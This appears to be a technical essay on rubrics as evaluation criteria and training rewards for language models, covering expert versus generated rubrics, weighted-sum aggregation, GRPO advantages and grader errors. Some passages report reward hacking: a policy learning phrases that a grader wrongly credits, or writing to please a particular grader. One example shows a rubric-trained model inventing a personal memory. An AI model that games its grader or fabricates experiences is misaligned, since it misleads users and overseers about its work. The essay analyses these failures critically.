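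*OfficeTown* defines a criterion's importance by what happens if an answer fails it. A critical failure makes the work essentially unusable, a major one substantially harms its purpose, and a minor one leaves the main result intact. Experts can probably agree on these consequences more easily than on importance in the abstract. For example, a doctor can ask what would happen to the patient if an answer left out a repeat test.

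In *Xpertbench* (2026), a model drafts the rubric from the prompt and an expert's reference answer. Experts then refine the draft and weight each criterion from 1 to 10, and at least one other expert in the field reviews the result. Starting from a model's draft saves work, but reviewers may stay too close to it, so Sharma and colleagues had people write every criterion from scratch.

*LifeSearch* (2026), which tests how well agents research practical questions, gives each criterion a weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. About 40% of its 4,014 criteria name a specific number, event or document, which makes them easy to check. A request for recommendations can have many good answers, so its criteria mainly check whether an answer compares the options well and respects the user's limits. Criteria about particular examples are optional unless the prompt asks for those examples.

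Two other projects produced rubrics for training. *ClinAlign* (2026) has 7,034 medical rubrics. For each draft, one physician made corrections, a second checked them, and both had to agree before the rubric was accepted. In all, 111 physicians took part. For *ARISE-RL* (2026), six in-house experts in travel planning and academic research wrote rubrics using a handbook in Chinese and English. The handbook required each criterion to be a single statement with an explicit condition for passing.

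### Whether experts agree when they use these rubrics

The studies behind these sets provide some evidence on disagreement between graders, the problem that led teachers to adopt rubrics. In *ClinAlign*, three physicians each chose the better of two answers, apparently without a rubric. They were unanimous in 55.2% of cases and split two to one in the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. If each answer was equally likely to be preferred, two physicians would agree 50% of the time by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.4.

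Experts agreed more when they judged single criteria. Two experts who marked answers to 101 *PRBench* tasks had an average kappa of 0.59. In *ProfBench*, a similar measure reached 0.91 when two more annotators from the same field repeated 1,127 verdicts. The studies used different questions and people, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits what Jonsson and Svingby found in schools. Agreement may have been higher in *ProfBench* because many of its criteria specify an exact figure or formula.

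### The cost of expert rubrics

Chen and colleagues consider cost the main limitation of having experts write rubrics. *ResearchRubrics* took more than 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours per prompt. At that rate, rubrics for 20,000 prompts, about as many as Gunjal and colleagues used to train models in medicine, would take 560,000 hours. At $86 an hour, the average pay Mercor reports, that work would cost about $48 million. A rubric as short as the doctor's takes much less time, but even at one hour each, 20,000 of them would cost $1.7 million.

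## Whether models can write the rubrics instead

A model can draft a rubric in seconds, so Gunjal and colleagues didn't have to pay doctors to write theirs. Most ways of generating rubrics still depend on human work, but often people have already done that work for another purpose.

| Method | What the model works from | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | The question and general advice on writing criteria | The advice |
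| Reference answer | The question and a trusted answer to it | The answer, unless a stronger model writes it |
| Contrast | A better and a worse answer to the same question | A choice between the two, or examples of expert work |
| Retrieval | Expert rubrics for similar questions | A stock of expert rubrics |
| Refinement by pass rates | A draft rubric and sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model | The choice of models, and any expert notes |

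### Writing from the prompt alone

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much accuracy a judge model loses when it writes its own rubric from the prompt alone. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. For each prompt, two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. A judge model then tried to pick the preferred answer, using either its own rubric or the human one. It was about 27 percentage points more accurate with the human rubrics.

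The models were good at checking what a prompt explicitly asked for, but often missed what it only implied. For example, a request for a walking tour for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes. Adding more model-written criteria soon stopped helping, while adding more human-written ones continued to raise accuracy.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers, because the researchers kept only pairs that were hard to judge. In many of these pairs, the worse answer was much longer or better formatted.

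### Adding a reference answer

A reference answer supplies facts that the model might otherwise get wrong. A model given the doctor's answer to the patient can put the 9% into a criterion without calculating it.

A reference answer is less useful for writing penalties, because it contains no mistakes to penalize. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the generated penalties from their rubrics, the trained model's score on HealthBench stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that writing a good penalty means anticipating a model's most common or dangerous errors, which often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

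### Contrasting good and bad answers

A developer can show a model two answers and ask what makes one better, instead of asking it what a good answer contains. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 36,600 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset. The model's suggestions went into a shared bank of criteria, and training then weighted each criterion so that preferred answers would outscore the rejected ones by a clear margin. For pairs that the rubrics still got wrong or barely right, a model wrote new answers that were plausible but inferior, and the researchers used these to find more criteria. For a new prompt, the system picks six criteria from the bank.

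The table shows how often one judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, chose the preferred answer on RubricBench.

| Rubric | All pairs | Safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| Written by the judge from the prompt | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| Chosen from the bank | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| Written by people | 83.1% | 92.5% |

Overall, the bank almost closed the gap. Some of RubricBench's pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs, which may have helped even though the researchers removed overlapping text. The bank did clearly worse than people on safety, where the judge's own rubrics were worse than using no rubrics. RubricBench has only about 80 safety pairs, but a gap of nearly nine points is still a reason for caution. A shared bank also can't contain the answer to each question, so a general criterion about correct calculations would leave the grader to work out the patient's 9% itself.

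*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses contrast with human writing to improve a model's writing. The model continues a passage by a skilled human writer, and the method then searches for criteria that score the human continuation as far above the model's as possible. The model is trained on those criteria, and the process repeats until no new criteria can separate the model's continuations from the human's. Nobody has to write a rubric or compare answers, but the method needs plenty of expert writing, so it would be harder to apply to doctors' replies to patients, which are mostly private.

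How a model derives its criteria can matter more than an extra stage of training. *Writer-R1* (2026) compared two kinds of generated rubric by training the same small writing model on each. The model trained on inductively built rubrics scored higher in all six kinds of writing tested. With supervised fine-tuning alone, it beat the model trained on the other rubrics with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

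### Retrieving experts' rubrics

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested whether existing rubrics help a model write new ones. For each new question from HealthBench, the system found 20 similar questions and put the physicians' rubrics for them in the prompt of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another model then rated how closely the new criteria matched the physicians' criteria for that question.

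On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity was 0.521 when the model was given only the question and 0.567 with retrieval. Giving it physicians' rubrics for 20 random questions resulted in 0.548, so more than half of the gain came from having any physicians' rubrics as examples. Retrieval had a clearer effect on scoring. The researchers scored physicians' answers to 300 questions with the generated rubrics and with the physicians' own, and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.426 for rubrics written from the question alone, 0.466 with random examples and 0.545 with retrieval. Retrieval also reduced the share of physicians' criteria that the model missed, from 56% to 41% by one measure, but it produced more near-duplicates.

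In one of the questions, a woman in labor at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The rubric the model wrote from her question alone rewards an answer for recommending a transfer to a hospital and listing warning signs. The physicians' rubric also covers what to do while waiting, such as raising her hips and not pushing the umbilical cord back if it comes out first. It also penalizes advice to perform maneuvers she can't do on herself during labor. Even when the model wrote its rubric with retrieval, it included neither point.

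The rubric written from the question alone also contains a basic scoring error. Half of its ten criteria describe good behavior but subtract points, such as −5 for an answer that "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". An answer that met all ten criteria would gain 17 points and lose 17, for a score of zero. Such errors may help explain why the physicians' answers averaged −0.04 under rubrics written from the question alone, compared with 0.37 under the physicians' own rubrics.

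### Rubricon

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe a method from Handshake AI that tests each criterion on sample answers. For every prompt, it collects five answers from a stronger model and three from a weaker one. A grader checks each answer against each criterion three times. The criterion's "edge" is the difference between the two models' pass rates:

$$e(c)=p_{\text{strong}}(c)-p_{\text{weak}}(c)$$

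For the patient's question, the results might look like this:

| Criterion | Stronger model's answers that pass | Weaker model's answers that pass | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that her chance of having the disease is about 9% | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Mentions the test result | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Tells her that she is almost certainly healthy | 1 of 5 | 2 of 3 | −0.47 |

Rubricon uses the edge in three steps:

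1. **Generate and select.** A model drafts five rubrics, and the one with the highest average edge becomes the starting point.
2. **Add.** The model takes missing criteria from the other drafts and checks that the rubric covers every request in the prompt. It then writes deliberately bad answers to find faults that the rubric overlooks, and an answer that meets every criterion to find what such an answer could still lack.
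3. **Prune.** Rubricon removes criteria with an edge below −0.10, and those that a weak or evasive answer could easily meet.

The researchers ran the last two steps twice. They then used the rubrics to rank answers from eight other models on four sets of tasks, including HealthBench, and compared the rankings with those from expert-written rubrics. The average correlation was 0.428, 9% higher than the 0.393 for the best alternative method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition. Simply combining all five drafts gave 0.402, but with about three times as many criteria to grade.

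A correlation of 0.428 is still modest. Two experts' rubrics wouldn't produce identical rankings either, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to the generator. The method also received expert-written answers or reasoning for HealthBench and for *PRBench*, the set of legal and financial questions, as did its closest rival.

The researchers also trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with each method's rubrics. The model trained with Rubricon scored 0.739 on 500 other prompts graded with physicians' rubrics, and the other model scored 0.708. The Rubricon model also scored higher with two other graders. The comparison did not include a model trained with the physicians' rubrics, so it doesn't show whether generated rubrics can replace them.

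Comparing a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's is useful only if the stronger model's answers are better. If all five of the stronger model's answers failed to recommend a repeat test and the weaker model's answers recommended one, Rubricon would remove the criterion for recommending it. Pruning can also remove safety checks. In a case of a severe reaction to peanuts, it deleted a criterion against reassuring the user that the situation is manageable at home, because an evasive answer would pass. After pruning, the ranking of answers moved closer to the physicians' ranking, but the rubric no longer had a separate criterion for the dangerous reassurance. A penalty for giving such reassurance would avoid the problem, but Rubricon's rubrics have only positive weights.

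Two other ideas failed. Showing the model experts' rubrics for other tasks didn't help, perhaps because Rubricon's instructions were already detailed or because its generator, GPT-5.1, was much stronger than Dhole and Agichtein's. Comparing sample answers with an expert's answer produced criteria that copied the expert too closely. For example, if a doctor had offered to book the next test today, a criterion might require a same-day appointment.

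### When the purpose is missing from the data

A model may write a sensible rubric that measures the wrong thing. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini write rubrics for school questions that already had human-written rubrics. They gave the model the question, sample solutions and up to ten student answers for each score.

One question asked students for testable scientific questions about the colors and patterns of guppies. The human-written rubric gives the top score for at least two such questions that refer to differences between individuals and sexes. The generated rubric instead rewards a "deep understanding" of concepts such as genetic variation. A student who asked two simple, testable questions about those differences could therefore get full marks under the human-written rubric but not the generated one.

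The researchers trained small models to score answers with each kind of rubric. On the German dataset that includes the guppy question, generated rubrics lowered scoring accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 3.9 points, and raised it in one. Results on an English dataset were mixed. GPT-4o mini is old and small, but a better model would still have lacked the curriculum and marking policy. Experts are most useful when a rubric depends on a purpose that nobody has written down.

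### Training on expert and generated rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different rewards, then tested each version on 1,000 other prompts using physicians' criteria.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Rubrics generated with reference answers | 35.9% |
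| Rubrics generated without reference answers | 32.0% |
| No rubric; grader compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |

The generated rubrics performed as well as the physicians', even though the test used physicians' criteria. In a related experiment, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, so a good generator may not need much help.

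This is good evidence that physicians don't have to write every training rubric themselves. But it covers only one small model, and an average score can hide rare, dangerous mistakes. The grader also saw the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10, which may have reduced the effect of faulty criteria.

There is weaker evidence that models learn better from expert rubrics than from generated ones. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 prompts with expert rubrics, and its score on a separate instruction-following test rose by 8.4 percentage points. An earlier project that used generated rubrics had raised scores on that test by 6.7 points. The two projects used different base models and training methods, so the researchers call the comparison suggestive, not controlled. They work for Surge AI, which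 sells expert-made data.

### Where experts matter most

Generated rubrics cost far less than expert-written ones. Grading sample answers for Rubricon's five drafts takes about 2,500 yes-or-no verdicts per prompt, but a small model can give them cheaply. Generated rubrics are also easier to update. Once a model has learned to give the patient the right figure, a developer can sample new answers and look for the remaining mistakes.

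The best reason to involve experts is that they are independent of the model. If a model wrongly puts a patient's chances at 90%, it may write that figure into both the answer and the rubric, and training would then reward the mistake. Using a different model to write the rubric helps only if that model doesn't make the same error.

Experts can also recognize what a person wants when the literal request is misleading. Mehta and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in Spanish. A literal rubric would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. But experts overlook things too, as the surgeons teaching colonoscopy did, so a doctor may find in a model's draft a point she would have left out.

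There is little evidence that paying experts to write each rubric is worth the cost for routine questions with trusted answers. The expense is easier to justify for questions like the one from the woman in labor, where a single missing criterion could matter more than the average score.

### Experts who edit drafts

Some projects use both models and experts, as *ClinAlign* did when physicians corrected drafts of its medical rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics, which they expect to take much less time than writing them from scratch. Handshake AI benefits from that advice because it sells expert work. Mehta and colleagues suggest that experts could write a small set of rubrics for models to extend.

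Besides correcting a criterion's wording, an expert can test whether the grader applies it correctly. At Surge AI, the writer of a criterion first marks a sample answer by hand and checks that the grader gives the same verdict. The writer then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the grader's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader flagged the phrase "his heart". The writer fixed this by defining what counted as poetic alliteration. The same check would work on a criterion drafted by a model.

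The main risk of editing is anchoring, where the draft limits what the expert considers. A doctor given 20 sensible criteria may improve several and never notice that none of them requires a repeat test. A second doctor reviewing the same list could easily miss the omission too. Doctors could reduce this risk by writing down the points they consider essential before opening the draft. To measure how much editing misses, a developer could have other doctors write rubrics from scratch for a random sample of the prompts, then count the essential criteria that appear only in those rubrics.

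## Turning rubric scores into a training reward

So far the doctor has used her rubric to score a few answers by hand. In reinforcement learning, a grader applies rubrics like hers to thousands of the policy's answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. One training step usually goes like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had it write 16.
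2. The grader decides which criteria each answer meets.
3. An aggregation rule turns those verdicts into one number, the reward.
4. The training program compares each answer's reward with the others in the group.
5. The program adjusts the policy's parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The next step uses new prompts and the updated policy. Gunjal and colleagues ran 300 steps.

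The policy normally never sees the rubric, so it has to work out the "about 9%" that the grader can read in the doctor's first criterion. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues also give the grader supporting material that they withhold from the policy.

### From verdicts to one score

The most common aggregation rule is a weighted sum. It works like *TutorBench*'s formula but also limits the result to between 0 and 1:

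$$r(y)=\min\left(1,\;\max\left(0,\;\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}\right)\right)$$

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ(*y*) is 1 if answer *y* meets it and 0 if not. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the patient who tested positive. The positive weights in the doctor's rubric add up to 13.

| Answer | What it does | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives 9% and separates true positives from false positives | 7 | 0.54 |
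| B | Meets every positive criterion except the figure | 8 | 0.62 |
| C | Meets every positive criterion | 13 | 1.00 |
| D | Says only that her chance is 90% | −4 | 0 |

Without the lower limit, D would get −0.31. With it, D gets the same reward as a blank answer, so training does not favor a blank answer over one that gives the patient a frightening wrong figure. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* applies the limit to each answer. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), HealthBench's official procedure instead averages the scores of all conversations and then applies the limit to the average. For training, it seems better to keep the negative scores.

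Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative scores by wording penalties as good behavior, such as "avoids misinformation", and dividing the total by the sum of all the weights. But a blank answer then earns points for the mistakes it doesn't make.

They also tried letting the grader combine the criteria itself. It reads the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric, with each criterion labeled "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall", and gives a single mark from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. This grader might mark B below A because B never answers the patient's question, regardless of their point totals. This method takes one verdict per answer instead of one per criterion, but nobody can trace a mark of 6 back to particular criteria.

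### GRPO and the group-relative advantage

A reward of 0.62 might be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, therefore compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt. The answer's advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *G* is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. The four rewards above have a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.36, which gives these advantages:

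- A: 0
- B: +0.22
- C: +1.29
- D: −1.51

Training makes C much more likely and D much less likely. It makes B slightly more likely and leaves A's probability unchanged, even though A answers the patient's question and B doesn't. If the doctor raised the weight of the figure from 5 to 9, A would get +0.33 and B would get −0.16.

Even with her original weights, answers that give the figure do better on average. The two that state 9% have an average advantage of +0.65, and the other two average −0.65. But GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In C, the sentence acknowledging the patient's worry gets as much credit as "about 9%", so the policy needs many such groups to learn which part of an answer earned the reward.

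The update then maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

where |*y*ᵢ| is the answer's length in tokens and ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The clip function keeps each update small. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the policy gave the "9" in answer C a probability of 0.10. Raising that to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further in the same update gains nothing more. The last term is a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

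Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate trivial differences. Suppose four answers meet 30, 30, 30 and 31 of 50 equally weighted criteria. The last one gets an advantage of +1.73, more than answer C got for being complete, even though a single grading error could account for the difference. DeepSeek left out the division when it trained its V3.2 model. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also describes subtracting only the mean. Under that rule, C would get +0.46 and the answer that met 31 criteria +0.015.

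When every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. If none of the policy's answers to the patient gave 9%, a program that checked only the figure would score them all 0, but the rubric would still give a higher score to an answer that advised a repeat test. Bhattarai and colleagues' main argument for using rubrics as rewards is that they give this kind of partial credit.

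### The Rubrics as Rewards experiments

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on their medical prompts and, separately, on their scientific ones. The model-written rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was the grader. They compared five kinds of reward:

- a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric
- a mark from 1 to 10 for how well the answer compares with a reference answer
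- the share of four generic criteria met, such as "is concise", with the same four for every prompt
- a weighted sum over the prompt's own rubric
- a single mark based on the whole rubric.

The single mark based on the whole rubric worked best overall. In the ICLR 2026 version, Gunjal and colleagues report a HealthBench score up to 31% higher than that of a model trained on marks given without a rubric, a relative gain equivalent to going from 24% to about 31%. The advantage over comparing answers with a reference answer was small. Generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because they missed what the prompt required.

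The researchers call the weighted sum potentially brittle, and faulty wording may be part of the reason. Their formula works only if every pitfall describes good behavior, but their instructions for writing medical rubrics required each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", so a pitfall could describe the mistake itself. Any pitfall that entered the sum in that form would have rewarded answers for making the mistake.

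The weights had only a small effect. The trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench with the model-written importance labels, 38.8% without them, and 34.9% with the labels but only the essential criteria. The grader gave a single overall mark, so it could judge which criteria were important without relying on the labels. Bad weights would probably do more harm if the reward were a weighted sum.

On the HealthBench training prompts, supervised fine-tuning on experts' answers gave a score of 20.4%, while reinforcement learning with physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%. But the score depends on how many of the physicians' criteria an answer meets. A doctor may write a good, short answer that leaves out half of them, and a model that imitates her will leave them out too. The result therefore shows that rubrics are better for raising rubric scores, but it doesn't show that patients would be better off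 with the rubric-trained model's answers.

The researchers also varied the grader. The table gives the trained model's score on medical questions with generated rubrics.

| Grader used in training | Mark without a rubric | Mark based on a rubric | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
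| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |

Rubrics helped the smallest grader most, which makes sense because deciding whether an answer mentions a repeat test requires less medical knowledge than judging the answer's overall quality. But the benefit doesn't shrink steadily as graders get larger, and with the 14-billion-parameter grader it almost disappears.

The HealthBench gains call for some caution for two reasons. GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and the main tests, so the trained model may partly have learned to write what that grader scores highly. The researchers also work for Scale AI, which sells rubrics and other expert-made training data.

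### Checklists compared with reward models

Reward models, which InstructGPT made standard, are the obvious alternative to rubrics. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on everyday requests. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations and had small models write answers of varying quality to each. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, identified ways those answers could fail and wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions, each weighted from 0 to 100.

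The same large model then scored two new answers to each instruction. It scored each answer 25 times on every item, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged those scores. If a program could check an item, such as whether a text contains three commas, they included the program's result in the average. The answer's overall score was the weighted average of its item scores.

The researchers trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than GRPO. DPO raises the probability of the higher-scoring answer in each pair relative to the lower-scoring one. They kept only the 40% of pairs whose answers differed most on at least one item.

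They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on pairs chosen by checklist and on pairs chosen by each of two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. In the tests below, a model does most or all of the judging. The last two rows show the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to one from a version of GPT-4.

| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
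|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1% | 82.0% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| FollowBench (answers that meet every requirement) | 71.4% | 69.5% | 70.4% | 75.3% |
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 51.3% | 55.1% | 50.8% | 54.6% |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 33.5% | 44.8% | 37.6% | 36.2% |

Checklists did best on tests that count the requirements an answer meets, which resemble checklists. Skywork did better on tests where the judge picked the better answer, and by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. So the paper's title is too strong for general conversation, although checklists were the only method that improved scores on every test.

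On FollowBench, the largest gains came from content requirements, such as a request to consider inflation when discussing interest rates. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists push a model to read the whole instruction, whereas other rewards may let it focus on only part of it.

Checklists were also worse than the reward models at a standard test of picking the better of two answers. On pairs about safety, they were right 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. A good score on such a test evidently doesn't guarantee a good training reward, but the safety result is a reason not to rely on checklists alone for dangerous requests. Grading all 130,000 instructions also took a lot of computing, about four days on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Cutting the 25 scores to five saved about half that time but lost some accuracy.

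### Rubicon and the training of style

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the largest published collection of rubrics for training. The method comes from the Chinese company Ant Group and is called Rubicon, which is unrelated to Handshake AI's Rubricon. The collection has more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, models, or both together. Some cover a single prompt and others a whole type of task. The researchers found that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains.

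They first removed prompts on which Qwen3-30B-A3B already scored very high, because it had little left to learn from them, and prompts on which it scored very low, because these were often faulty. They then trained the model on the remaining prompts, just over 5,000. Its average score on seven tests, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and following instructions, rose from 65.3 to 70.5. DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 20 times as large, scored 68.1.

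Training with one kind of rubric lowered the model's scores on other skills. Training only with creativity and empathy rubrics lowered two scores for following instructions by about 6 points each, and training only with instruction-following rubrics lowered a score for emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. Huang and colleagues call this the seesaw effect. They reduced it by training on instructions first and on creative and emotional tasks afterward.

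Many of the rubrics concern style. One, for "plain narrative", rewards short sentences, concrete details and restrained emotion, and penalizes anything that sounds like AI or preaching. In an example from the researchers, the question is "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The original model replies that it has no personal experiences and asks about the user's. The trained model describes the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with legs trembling and lungs burning.

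The researchers present this as a more human and expressive style. The model also invented the memory it describes, and the rubric has no criterion about honesty. The style isn't particularly plain either, since the model calls its body "a symphony of ache" and has the mountain respond to it "like a whispered secret". The example is good evidence that rubrics can greatly change a model's style, but weaker evidence that they produce the style their writers describe.

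### Using rubrics to guide exploration

GRPO can reinforce only what the policy sometimes does already. If none of the policy's 16 answers advises the patient to have a repeat test, GRPO cannot reinforce that advice by comparing them.

In 2025, Yang Zhou and colleagues proposed a remedy called RuscaRL, which puts some of the rubric's criteria in the prompt while the policy writes its practice answers. The number of criteria varies within each group of answers so that the answers vary in quality, and the researchers gradually remove the criteria from the prompts as training goes on. For the patient's question, one prompt might include the criterion that the answer recommend a repeat test. The grader would reward an answer that did so, and the policy could learn to recommend the test without that criterion in the prompt. RuscaRL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on 500 HealthBench conversations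 from 23.6 to 50.3.

A rubric can also guide training without a grader. A copy of the model is given the rubric, and the original learns to match the copy's probabilities for each token without being given the rubric. The original therefore gets feedback on every token, not just one score for the whole answer. Developers use much the same self-distillation with expert answers. On medical and science questions, small models trained this way met about as many criteria as models trained with GRPO and a grader, though GRPO sometimes did better with a stronger grader.

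### Rubric rewards in published training pipelines

Developers of at least two leading open-weight models have described using rubrics as rewards. DeepSeek trained V3.2, released in late 2025, with GRPO on a mixture of tasks. Reasoning tasks used rule-based rewards, such as whether the final answer was correct. For general tasks, a reward model judged each answer against a rubric specific to the prompt. DeepSeek also used rubrics to train the model to search for information, scoring accuracy and practical helpfulness. It combined all these tasks in a single stage to keep the model from forgetting one skill while learning another, whereas Huang and colleagues had used separate stages to avoid conflicts between skills.

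Moonshot's K2, from July 2025, grades its own answers by comparing them in pairs against three sets of rubrics, instead of using a weighted sum. One set describes the values Moonshot wants in an assistant, another aims to prevent reward hacking, and people wrote the third for particular kinds of instruction. K2 can weigh most of these criteria against its own judgment. Moonshot kept training the grader on tasks with checkable answers so that its judgment would stay accurate. *Kimi K2* also mentions prompts and rubrics that experts wrote for complex instructions.

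Moonshot also uses rubrics to select training data. According to Kimi, its website for the model, K2 uses software tools in simulated tasks, and a grader checks these tasks against rubrics and keeps only the good examples.

K2 ranked fifth among all models and first among open ones in user votes on LMSYS Arena that July. Moonshot changed many other things in training K2, so no one can say how much the rubrics contributed.

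Systems that search the web and write long reports also rely on rubrics, because a report has no single correct text. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains such a system with weighted criteria for each question. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the rubric score makes up half the reward. Format and citation quality count for 20% each, and the use of search for 10%. The grader scores each criterion from 0 to 4 instead of giving a yes or no.

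Mixing different rewards generally seems sensible. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. They also describe mathematics rubrics that penalize bad reasoning a check of the final answer would miss.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they calculate rewards. The prompts and checklists that data companies buy from professionals would suit this kind of training, but they are also useful for testing.

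### Gains on tests that don't use rubrics

A model trained on rubrics could score higher on a rubric-based test just by mentioning more of what graders look for. Tests that have a fixed answer, or that use a program to check the result, are less vulnerable to this.

Gunjal and colleagues tested models on GPQA Diamond, which is multiple choice. A model trained with science rubrics scored up to 7% higher than one trained on marks given without a rubric. This gain is also relative, so if the second model answered 35% of the questions correctly, the first would answer about 37.5%. The gain is much smaller than the one on HealthBench, but it suggests that the model learned more than how to satisfy a grader.

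Results for the other methods are mixed. IFEval, in the table below, uses programs to check whether responses follow instructions such as a minimum word count. AIME and MATH-500 contain math problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming tasks.

| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists | IFEval, strict scoring | 72.5 | 72.6 |
| Checklists | IFEval, lenient scoring | 75.0 | 77.3 |
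| Rubicon | IFEval | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| Rubicon | AIME 2024 | 77.5 | 81.7 |
| Rubicon | AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| Rubicon | MATH-500 | 94.8 | 94.6 |
| Rubicon | GPQA Diamond | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| Rubicon | LiveCodeBench | 63.8 | 59.4 |

The average score on the five reasoning tests fell slightly, from 73.8 to 73.4. Huang and colleagues emphasize the gains in mathematics, but the losses in science and programming are about as large. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 4-point gain for 2024 means the model solved about one more problem. The rubrics weren't meant to improve reasoning, and training on style and empathy seems to have done it little overall harm.

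When a model judge picks the better of two answers, length and formatting can influence its choice. *RubricArmor* (2026) compares several ways of generating rubrics by training three models on about 2,000 user requests with GRPO. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another method, ChasingTail, had the highest ordinary win rates but fell behind RubricArmor once the comparison controlled for length and style.

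Training on rubrics doesn't have to make answers longer, though. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment with 402 prompts and an average of 7.4 criteria per prompt, which experts had selected and checked. On 81 prompts held back for testing, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, while the average length fell by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens. Grading some 12,800 training answers cost about $12, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the last two passes.

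## Grading errors and how training exploits them

The grader's verdicts determine the policy's reward, and some of those verdicts are wrong. Suppose a reply tells the patient "we'll keep an eye on this", and the grader counts that as advice to have a repeat test. The policy gains 2 of the doctor's 13 points for advice it never gave, and training makes the phrase more likely in later replies. Researchers estimate how often graders make such mistakes by comparing their verdicts with people's, usually on answers from models that were not trained against the grader.

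### False positives, false negatives and macro-F1

A grader gives a false positive when it marks a criterion as met but the trusted human verdict is that it isn't. A false negative is the opposite mistake. A false positive usually gives the policy unearned points, but it takes points away when the criterion is a penalty. For example, if a rubric deducts 4 points for putting the patient's chance at 90%, a reply that the grader wrongly decides has done this loses 4 points.

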